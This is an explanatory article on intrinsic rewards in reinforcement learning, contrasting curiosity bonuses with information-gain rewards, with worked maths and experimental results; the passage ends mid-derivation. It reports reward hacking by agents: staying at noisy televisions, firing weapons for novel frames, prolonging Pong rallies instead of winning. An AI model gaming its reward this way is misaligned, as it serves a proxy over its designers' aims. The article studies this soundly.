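# Information-gain rewards and curiosity bonuses in reinforcement learning: how they differ, and how an information reward is exploited when the wrong actions can earn it

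## What is an intrinsic reward, and how is uncertainty measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more of it. In many problems the reward for doing the job itself comes rarely or late, so designers add an intrinsic reward for exploring or finding things out. One common kind, the curiosity bonus, is given for observations that are new or that the agent predicted badly. Another, the information-gain reward, is given for a reduction in uncertainty about a specified unknown, called the target, such as the layout of a maze or the goal of the person the agent is working for. Comparing the two requires a measure of uncertainty, which information theory provides.

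### Agents, policies and returns

At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and returns a reward. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) write the expected reward as a function $r(s,a)$ of the current state $s$ and the action $a$. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which usually assigns a probability to each available action in each state.

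Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.35 to the return at step 10 but only 0.12 at step 20. Yuan (2022) notes in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that when $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximises only its immediate reward.

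The task reward, which much of the literature calls the extrinsic reward, is the reward for the job itself, such as a correct final answer. It is sparse when almost every step returns zero. An agent that starts by acting more or less at random may then make thousands of attempts without receiving a non-zero reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Early success can also mislead an agent. Yuan illustrates the exploration–exploitation trade-off with a gambler in front of several slot machines with unknown payout rates. If the gambler settles on whichever machine has paid best after a few pulls, he may miss a better one, but trying all of them evenly wastes most of the money.

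An intrinsic reward tilts the balance towards exploration. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form of the combined reward:

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \eta \, r_{\text{intrinsic}}(s,a)$$

Here $\eta$ is a weight, which the designer can shrink as training goes on. The second term changes the problem the agent is solving. Suppose completing the task earns a reward of 1, $\eta$ is 0.1, and some activity earns an intrinsic reward of 1 per step. Without discounting, ten steps of that activity are worth as much as completing the task, so an agent that has to choose between finishing and eleven more steps of the activity earns more from the activity. Caron and colleagues therefore look for intrinsic rewards that fade to zero once the agent's model of its surroundings is good.

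### Belief, surprise and entropy

A belief, in the technical sense, is a set of probabilities over the possible values of something unknown. Take a shop's assistant program that receives the message "cancel my order" from a customer with four open orders: a shirt, a coat, a lamp and a chair. With nothing else to go on, the belief gives each order a probability of 1/4. The assistant asks whether the order is for clothing, and the customer answers yes. Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one. For a hypothesis $h$ and an observation $o$,

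$$P(h \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(o)}$$

If the customer means the shirt, a yes is certain, so $P(o \mid h)$ is 1. The prior probability of the shirt is 1/4 and the overall probability of a yes is 1/2, so the shirt's new probability is 1/2. The coat's probability also rises to 1/2, and the probabilities of the lamp and the chair drop to zero.

Surprise measures how unexpected an observation was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model assigned to the observation beforehand, and its unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. The customer's yes had a probability of 1/2, so its surprise was 1 bit. An answer with a probability of 1/4 would have 2 bits of surprise, and a certain answer would have none.

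Entropy is surprise averaged over everything that might turn out to be the case:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Four equally likely orders have an entropy of 2 bits. The answer ruled out two of them, and the two equally likely orders that remain have 1 bit of uncertainty. For the same number of options, entropy is lower when the probabilities are uneven. Yuan measures entropy in nats, which use natural logarithms, and finds 1.39 for four equally likely options (the same 2 bits) and 1.28 for options with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

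All this concerns an answer that has already arrived. An agent has to pick its question beforehand, and for that the relevant quantity is mutual information. Writing $G$ for the unknown and $A$ for the answer, it is the entropy of the belief now, minus the entropy that will remain on average once the answer is in:

$$I(G;A) = H(G) - H(G \mid A)$$

The clothing question leaves two possible orders whether the customer answers yes or no, so its mutual information with the order is 1 bit. The question "Is it the shirt?" has a 1/4 probability of a yes, which identifies the order and removes 2 bits of uncertainty. A no leaves three candidates, or 1.58 bits, so it removes only 0.42 bits. The average is 0.81 bits, so the clothing question is the better one to ask, even though the shirt question sometimes removes more uncertainty.

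Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, take this expected drop in entropy as the ideal measure of a clarifying question's value. The expected drop can never be negative, but a single answer can still leave a belief more spread out, for instance when it casts doubt on something that had looked nearly certain.

### Uncertainty that data can and cannot remove

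In the shop example, the surprise of each answer equals the drop in entropy it causes, because the customer's order fully determines the reply. When observations are also partly random, the two quantities differ, and this explains most of the difference between curiosity bonuses and information-gain rewards.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a coin that may or may not be fair. Flipping it more reduces your uncertainty about its bias, so this uncertainty is called reducible, or epistemic. Even if you knew the bias perfectly, you still couldn't tell how the next flip would land, and this remaining randomness is called irreducible, or aleatoric.

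Some numbers make the split concrete. Suppose the coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and both are equally likely. Heads and tails on the first flip then look equally probable, so the flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If you knew the bias, the entropy would be 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are the mutual information between the flip and the bias. In general, for an observation $Y$ and an unknown parameter $\theta$,

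$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid \theta) + I(Y;\theta)$$

where the first term on the right is the irreducible part and the second is the reducible part. Now flip the coin once and see heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The next flip has a total entropy of 0.68 bits, of which 0.47 are still irreducible, and so it offers only 0.21 bits about the bias. After a few dozen flips that figure is practically zero. The average surprise per flip never falls below 0.47, which is why a bonus for surprise can hold an agent at a source of pure noise, while a reward for information about the bias dries up.

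Textbooks commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, as does the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019). *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that this depends on where the data comes from. Some uncertainty remains however much data the usual source provides, but one sample from another source would remove it. For example, an agent that can only search the web will not learn a customer's private budget however many pages it reads, though one question to the customer would settle it. The objection matters for information-gain rewards because the agent's available actions determine which uncertainty it can reduce.

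The mutual information between a prediction and a model's parameters can be computed exactly for a coin with two possible biases, but any larger problem needs an approximation. Grünefeld and colleagues note that it has no tractable estimator at the scale of language models.

### Goals the agent cannot see

In many problems, the agent cannot observe the full state. The standard formal model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) sets out in full. After each action, the agent receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. The agent keeps a belief over the possible states and updates it by Bayes' rule.

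When the agent is a language model working for a person, the hidden state is often what the person wants. *IntentRL* (2026) describes an agent that asks a user clarifying questions before a long research job begins. The questions are the agent's actions, and the hidden state is the user's complete intent, which stays fixed during the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the intent can change from one turn to the next, and the agent sees only the user's messages and the history. An answer that was informative at turn 2 may therefore be out of date by turn 5. A language model also keeps no explicit table of probabilities over goals, so anyone measuring its belief has to recover it from the probabilities the model assigns to text.

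### Training on groups of attempts

A language model is a policy whose smallest actions are tokens, the word fragments it writes one after another. A widely used method for training it by reinforcement is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the current model produces a group of attempts, and a checker or a reward model scores every one. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

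$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, called the advantage, is positive for attempts that beat the group average. Training makes tokens in those attempts more likely and tokens in the others less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 attempts per question, with rewards for a correct answer and for the required format. If only correctness counted and 4 of the 16 were right, each right attempt would get an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 failed, as can happen when task rewards are sparse, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the group.

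Basic GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. This is crude but workable for a short mathematical answer. But an agent that browses, calls tools and talks to a user takes many turns, where a turn is one complete response by the model and whatever comes back. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) points out that GRPO gives all of these turns the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns. In a failed run of that length, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

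Credit for a single turn is the share of the final outcome that the turn is responsible for. Zhang defines it precisely by restoring the situation just before the turn and comparing the average final reward after the agent's action with the average after a stated alternative. If the task succeeds 20% of the time after the agent's action and 70% after the alternative, and success earns a reward of 1, the credit is −0.5. These comparisons are resource-intensive because they require restarting the environment from the middle of a run, and Zhang shows that transcripts alone can't always determine even whether the credit is positive or negative.

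An information-gain reward can score a turn without waiting for the task to end. Zhang rightly cautions against treating information gain and causal contribution as the same quantity. A question may remove much uncertainty about a detail that doesn't affect whether the task succeeds.

### Reward hacking and scope

Reward hacking means earning a reward through behaviour that its designer did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping sources: a scoring rule that departs from the designer's purpose and an environment with loopholes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their definition is stricter, and applies only when optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward.

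The scope of a reward is the set of actions that are allowed to earn it. Deng and colleagues give their information-gain reward only for clarifying questions to the user, and a turn without a question scores zero. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) extends the scope to queries that check facts with a separate verifier. The reward's target is the user's goal for a clarifying question and the correct next action for a check.

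## How does a curiosity bonus pay for surprise, and why does noise attract it?

A curiosity bonus usually needs a model that predicts something about what the agent will observe. The worse the prediction, the higher the bonus, so the agent earns most in places its model has not yet learned, and visiting them supplies the data the model lacks. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), the controller receives reward whenever its model's expectation and reality disagree. As the model improves, the reward shrinks, and the controller becomes "bored" and turns to something the model still predicts badly. Schmidhuber (2010) dates this first version to 1990.

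The 1991 paper also identifies the main flaw. If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making errors there however long it trains, and the controller keeps collecting reward for them. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions, which measures learning, instead of the errors themselves. Improvement is harder to compute, though, and several prominent designs of the 2010s went back to rewarding error or novelty.

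### Prediction error in a learned feature space

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the bonus as the surprise of the next observation:

$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ is a network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features. If the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width around a best guess, the surprise equals the squared distance between the guess and the outcome, up to a scale factor and an added constant, so in practice the bonus is a squared prediction error.

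The choice of features matters a great deal. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent that watches leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict the position of every leaf, so a bonus for errors in raw pixels stays high, although the leaves have no effect on the agent. Their design trains two models alongside the policy. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Training it also shapes $\phi$, which has no reason to encode the leaves because they don't help to identify the action. A forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. Its error is the bonus:

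$$r_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Pathak and colleagues tested the design in VizDoom, a 3D game, on a map of nine rooms with a task reward of 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the learning algorithm always solved the task with a bonus and never without one. From 350 steps away, the agent with learned features reached a perfect score in 66% of runs (only three per method), while the agent with a bonus for pixel errors never succeeded. They then replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the 270-step version. The agent with learned features still reached a perfect score, and the pixel-based agent did much worse.

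The bonus fades as the forward model learns, and this can happen too early. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward except the bonus. Its policy carried over fairly well to the third level, with an average distance score of 319. When they continued training there, the score dropped to 98. The agent couldn't get past a difficult spot, and its model had already learned everything before that spot, so almost no bonus was left and the policy deteriorated.

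### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave up predicting the future. Their method uses two networks that receive the same observation $x$. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and its output is an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor $\hat f$ trains on the observations the agent has collected, and learns to reproduce the target network's output. The bonus is the remaining error:

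$$r(x) = \big\|\hat f(x;\theta) - f(x)\big\|^2$$

Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the predictor's error indicates how unfamiliar an observation is. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number in training rose. A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target network on every input, which would eliminate the bonus everywhere, but ordinary training did not generalise that far.

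The reason for this design is that prediction errors have several causes. The model may have seen too little data, the outcome may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find the best fit. Only a lack of data indicates novelty. The target network's output is a fixed function of the observation, and the predictor can represent that function, so randomness and missing information should no longer contribute to the error.

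### Counts and pseudo-counts

A bonus can also measure novelty by counting how many times, $N(s,a)$, the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. A standard bonus is proportional to $N(s,a)^{-1/2}$, so the bonus at a count of four is half the bonus at a count of one. The square root has a statistical basis, since the uncertainty of an average also shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

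Plain counts are of little use with images, because the same frame hardly ever appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with a pseudo-count. They train a density model, which assigns a probability to each frame. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a frame before the model trains on it, and $\rho'$ the probability immediately afterwards. If the model were simply counting, with $\hat N$ appearances of the frame among $\hat n$ frames, then

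$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

Suppose seeing a frame once more raises the probability the model assigns it from 2% to 2.97%. The pseudo-count is then 2, as if the frame had appeared twice in a hundred frames. Seeing a very familiar frame again barely changes the model, so that frame's pseudo-count is large. The main experiments used a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which gives 0.5 for a completely new frame, 0.035 at a pseudo-count of 2 and 0.005 at 100.

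Bellemare and colleagues' density model ignores actions and the order of frames, so it does not predict what comes next. They still proved that, for a broad class of density models, $\hat N^{-1/2}$ is never smaller than the information gained about the model. The theory also requires the density model to learn more slowly over time, a condition that *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) carries over to a more powerful neural model.

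### What the bonuses achieved

The usual test for these methods was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart and most rooms contain deadly traps. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points. When they added the bonus to a second learning algorithm and ran it on 60 Atari games, the number on which it failed to clearly beat random play fell from 15 to 10.

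Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation with a bonus for next-state prediction error and with no bonus, on six games where rewards are rare. These were their final average scores:

| Game | Random network distillation | Next-state prediction error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
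| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation made a large difference on three of the six games and little on the others. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it was the first method to beat the average human score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and its best agent often found 22 rooms. Finishing the level was much harder, because the agent has to save two keys for the last doors instead of using them on nearer doors that give a reward immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small for the agent to learn to do so. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that the agent keeps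 earning a bonus for such dangerous moments because they stay rare in its experience.

Curiosity can work surprisingly well without a task reward. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 environments using only prediction error. Agents with inverse-model features outscored random play on 75% of the Atari games, and another agent reached 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* Games suit this reward because progress usually brings new scenes, and dying sends the player back to a familiar start. But the bonus can also reward something other than the game's objective. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a summary of both projects, describes a *Pong* agent that prolonged rallies when it could have won. In *Bowling*, the agent played better than agents trained on the score. OpenAI's explanation is that the flashing scoreboard after a strike was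 hard to predict.

These bonuses also require little computation. Random network distillation needs one extra pass through a network for each batch of observations. It works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm that optimises a policy, and it handles images and many parallel games. Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement had no equally practical version at the time.

### The noisy television

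An agent rewarded for prediction errors should, in theory, never leave a television showing random pictures. Burda and colleagues implemented this thought experiment in a 3D maze of nine rooms for their large-scale study. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal, where it would receive a task reward of 1. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It did not find the goal in any trial without a curiosity bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time when the bonus was added.

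Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tested two bonuses that rewarded errors in predicting the next observation. One used features from an inverse model, as in Pathak and colleagues' design, and the other used features from a fixed random network. (The second is different from random network distillation, which makes no prediction about the next step.) They write that the television "drastically slows down learning" with both bonuses, and they show this in learning curves but don't quantify the delay. With long enough training, some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently.

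Inverse-model features had worked despite white noise in VizDoom, but the agent could not control that noise. Here, the inverse model is trained to infer from the screen when the agent has pressed the channel button. Training therefore encourages the features to encode the picture, and the forward model cannot predict which picture will come next.

The same problem appeared in *Montezuma's Revenge*, without any television. In Burda and colleagues' set-up, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen, a common precaution against memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Near a doorway, the agent therefore could not predict whether the next frame would show the current room or the neighbouring one. The agent with the next-state bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. As the table shows, it scored 400, while an agent with no bonus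 scored 2,497.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar failure in the mazes of DMLab, another 3D simulator. The standard controls include a button that fires a weapon. In mazes where task reward was rare, an agent with Pathak and colleagues' bonus learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in ways its model predicted badly. With no task reward, the agent with the bonus covered 72 grid cells, compared with 191 for an agent without it. Removing the fire button didn't solve the problem. The agents then covered 87 and 217 cells, and the one with the bonus tended to stay near walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes most of the view.

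Savinov and colleagues also put a television showing static in the corner of the agent's view and measured task reward. Reward fell from 23.8 to 7.7 with Pathak and colleagues' bonus, but it also fell from 27.0 to 11.6 with no bonus. Much of the drop with the bonus must therefore come from the static making the task itself harder to learn.

### Why noise keeps paying

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

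$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Variance is the part of the prediction error that comes from having seen too little data, and it shrinks with experience. Bias comes from a model that is systematically wrong, for instance because it is too simple. Noise is the irreducible randomness of the outcome. An agent should explore where variance is high, but it observes only the total error.

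For example, a one-pixel television might turn black (0) or white (1) with equal probability whenever the agent presses a button. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however many times the agent has pressed the button. A step along a new corridor may also earn a bonus of 0.25 at first, but that bonus falls towards zero as the model learns the corridor.

This steady bonus can add up to more than the task reward. Suppose the bonus has a weight of 0.01, the discount factor is 0.99, and reaching a goal 350 steps away earns a task reward of 1. Discounted over those 350 steps, the goal adds only 0.03 to the return, while pressing the button forever adds 0.25. The agent's best policy is then to stay at the television, even if it has already learned the way to the goal. If the weight is 0.001, pressing the button adds only 0.025, slightly less than the goal. How badly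 noise distracts an agent therefore depends on the weight of the bonus and the distance to the task reward, as well as on the noise.

When the bonus uses log probabilities, its expected value under a perfect model equals the entropy of the next observation, as in the coin example. The agent therefore prefers the most random source it can find. Burda and colleagues add that even a deterministic process looks like noise if the model is too simple or the agent can't see something that determines the outcome.

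### Repairs and their limits

Pathak and colleagues' features filter out noise unrelated to the agent's actions, but the maze experiment shows that they fail when the agent can trigger the noise. Burda and colleagues point out that the features may also leave out important things that the agent can't immediately control.

OpenAI described random network distillation as "immune to the noisy-TV problem". This holds for the doorway in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the next frame is unpredictable but shows one of two familiar rooms, so the predictor's error is small either way. But every frame of static is a new input, so the bonus stays high until the predictor learns to generalise across static. A count-based bonus fades for a television with 30 channels, because the agent soon sees each one many times, but it stays high for static if each frame is counted as a separate state, because no frame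 repeats. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests the two cases separately by running random network distillation twice in a grid world with a noisy half, once with the agent's coordinates as input and once with the noisy picture.

Later experiments contradict the claim that random network distillation is immune to noise. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) uses a 3D maze in which the agent carries the television and can watch it at any time. Random network distillation gave its highest bonuses for watching, and its agent did no better at the task than one with no bonus. But the damage can be mild. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a noisy television lowered the success rate of random network distillation by about 11%, against 8% for a rival method, although the agent spent two to four times as long in the television's room.

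Another repair estimates the noise and subtracts it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to output a prediction $\hat s_j$ for each of the $D$ numbers in the next observation, together with an estimate $\hat\sigma_j^2$ of how much that number varies at random. The bonus is

$$r = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big[(s_j - \hat s_j)^2 - \lambda\,\hat\sigma_j^2\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of the estimated noise to remove. The training loss divides each squared error by the estimated variance, so the network can reduce its loss on unpredictable outcomes by reporting a high variance. A second term penalises high variance, which stops it from reporting noise everywhere. For the one-pixel television, the network should learn a variance of 0.25. With $\lambda = 1$, each press then earns $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$.

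Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A plain error bonus stayed higher for the random pairs, while the corrected bonus became equal for both kinds. They then built grid worlds of four and six rooms with a television that the agent could switch. Only the agent with the corrected bonus explored much of these worlds. With no television, it explored about as well as the agent with the plain bonus.

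The network also has to learn to estimate the noise. Hou, An and Du (2025) object in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that this approach needs a lot of data before it can recognise noise, so noise still dominates early exploration. The formula also removes the bonus for anything difficult but learnable that the network mistakes for noise.

Savinov and colleagues base the bonus on reachability instead of prediction. Their agent stores observations from the current episode, and a trained network estimates whether the agent could get from any of them to the present one in a few steps. The bonus is high only if the network estimates that it could not. A new television channel is one button press away from the old one, so it earns very little. With no task reward, this agent covered 475 grid cells, while an agent without a bonus covered 191. Static on the screen still reduced its task reward from 26.2 to 18.7,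 but this was a smaller proportional loss than the other agents had. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) also bases its bonus on how observations relate over time, and its agent covered every state of a 256 × 256 grid that contained a noisy region.

Another option is to train several models and reward the agent when their predictions disagree. For a random event, this disagreement shrinks as the models all learn the same average outcome. But Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration around noise an open problem, because it is hard to tell early in training whether an error comes from randomness or from a lack of data.

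## How does an information-gain reward pay for learning instead?

Unlike a curiosity bonus, an information-gain reward depends on how much an observation changes the agent's belief about a target. In exploration research, the target is usually the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine what follows each action. A random picture on a television can be very surprising, but an agent that already knows the pictures are random has no reason to revise its belief about the rules when it sees another, so it gets no reward.

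### Measuring a change of belief

Let $p(\theta)$ be the agent's belief about the target $\theta$ before an observation $o$, and $p(\theta \mid o)$ its belief afterwards. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new belief from the old one:

$$\text{gain}(o) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(\theta \mid o)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big] = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid o)}{p(\theta)}$$

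For each possible value of the target, divide its new probability by its old one and take the logarithm, then average these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. The result is zero if the belief stays the same and positive otherwise.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the average of this quantity in 1956 as a measure of how informative an experiment is, and David MacKay used it in 1992 to choose training data for a learning algorithm. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) cites both as sources of the reward.

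Bayes' rule shows how it relates to surprise. For every value of $\theta$, the ratio of new to old probability is $p(o \mid \theta)/p(o)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$-\log_2 p(o) = \log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid o)}{p(\theta)} - \log_2 p(o \mid \theta)$$

The left side is the surprise of the observation, and it does not depend on $\theta$. Averaging the right side over the new belief therefore leaves the left side as it was:

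$$\text{surprise}(o) = \text{gain}(o) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid o)}\big[-\log_2 p(o \mid \theta)\big]$$

The last term is the surprise that would remain if the agent had known $\theta$ all along. Averaging once more, over everything the agent might observe, gives

$$\text{expected surprise} = I(o;\theta) + H(o \mid \theta)$$

Expected surprise is thus the expected information gain plus the irreducible noise, as in the coin example. Elmoznino and colleagues prove this identity for agents that move through an environment step by step. An information-gain reward includes only the first term, $I(o;\theta)$, whereas a surprise bonus includes both.

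### A sensor and a screen

Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can read a sensor that reports the bit but is wrong 10% of the time, or it can look at a screen that shows one of eight patterns at random. The agent knows how both devices work, and it is rewarded for gaining information about the bit.

Each pattern has a probability of 1/8, so a look at the screen always brings 3 bits of surprise. It reveals nothing about the bit, so the information gain is 0. The sensor has the same probabilities as the coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, so its first reading has 1 bit of surprise. If it shows a 1, the belief that the bit is 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the KL divergence is

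$$0.9\,\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

An agent rewarded for surprise therefore watches the screen, while one rewarded for information reads the sensor. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a similar result for a machine that offers either an informative inspection or a randomly changing display. An agent that maximises surprise skips the inspection at every discount factor, however much it values future rewards.

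Repeating each action produces these averages, in bits:

| Look | Sensor: surprise | Sensor: information gain | Screen: surprise | Screen: information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 0.531 | 3 | 0 |
| 2nd | 0.680 | 0.211 | 3 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.589 | 0.120 | 3 | 0 |
| 4th | 0.529 | 0.060 | 3 | 0 |
| 5th | 0.504 | 0.035 | 3 | 0 |

The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the total expected gain from all readings cannot exceed 1 bit. The first five readings account for 0.957 bits of it.

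These are averages, and a single reading can earn a quite different reward. Suppose the first reading is a 1 and the second a 0, so the belief returns from 0.9 to 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.737 bits, more than the first reading earned, because the belief moved a long way. But the agent is now less certain than before, so a reward defined as the drop in entropy would be −0.531 bits. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define the gain as this drop. Averaged over both possible second readings, the two definitions give the same 0.211 bits, so the choice makes no difference to an agent that plans with its own expectations. But it matters to a learning algorithm that receives one sampled reward at a time, because the KL divergence rewards a contradictory reading and the entropy drop penalises it.

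### Agents that seek only knowledge

The strongest theoretical results concern idealised agents with no task reward. Such an agent assigns a probability to each environment it might be in and plans its actions to learn which one is real. An early version, proposed by Laurent Orseau in 2011, sought observations that had a low probability under the weighted mixture of candidate environments. This works if every candidate is deterministic, because the agent can then be unsure of an observation only if it doesn't know which candidate is true. It fails if candidates can be random. In a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that this agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

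*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the replacement, which rewards the agent for information gained about which candidate is true. The paper shows that this agent does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. The last result is demanding because an agent can easily learn to predict its own routine and remain ignorant of everything else. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that in deterministic computable environments, both the surprise-seeking and the information-seeking agent eventually do as well as the best possible policy for their respective rewards. Even in these environments, however, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the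 surprise-seeking agent can fail to explore if its probabilities for the next observation add up to less than one. This happens under Solomonoff's prior, a theoretical starting belief that covers every computable environment.

Aslanides and colleagues also describe an agent called BayesExp, which combines this kind of exploration with a task. It normally pursues the task reward, but when the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, it seeks information for a fixed period. The threshold gradually falls to zero. In the long run, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best policy vanishes, which isn't true in general of AIXI, the standard idealised agent that maximises task reward under a Bayesian belief. Aslanides and colleagues stress that all of these agents are models of rational behaviour and not meant as practical algorithms.

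In a small enough environment, an agent can come close to the ideal by counting. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated mazes of rooms and corridors in which agents tallied every move to estimate where each action leads. The information-gain reward was the KL divergence between the estimates after and before a move. Across 135 classes of environment, it was the best of six intrinsic rewards at leading agents to undiscovered states and at producing an accurate model. A surprise reward also did well on both measures, but agents seeking surprise tended to stay in a room with random transitions after they had learned enough about that room. A novelty reward, given for reaching rarely visited states, was better than either at getting agents to visit all states evenly. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three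 measures.

### VIME: how far the weights would move

In larger environments an agent can neither list the candidates nor count every move. Its model of the dynamics is a neural network, whose weights are together written $\theta$, and an exact Bayesian update needs an integral over every possible setting of them. *VIME* (variational information maximizing exploration; Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates this update. Its network stores a bell curve for each weight, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, instead of a single number. After each step in the environment, VIME calculates how far the curves would shift if the network learned from that one transition. The intrinsic reward is the KL divergence between the shifted curves and the current ones.

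To save time, Houthooft and colleagues use a single approximate update. For the means, their formula then reduces to

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{\lambda^2}{2} \sum_i \sigma_i^2 \left(\frac{\partial \log p(s' \mid s,a)}{\partial \mu_i}\right)^2$$

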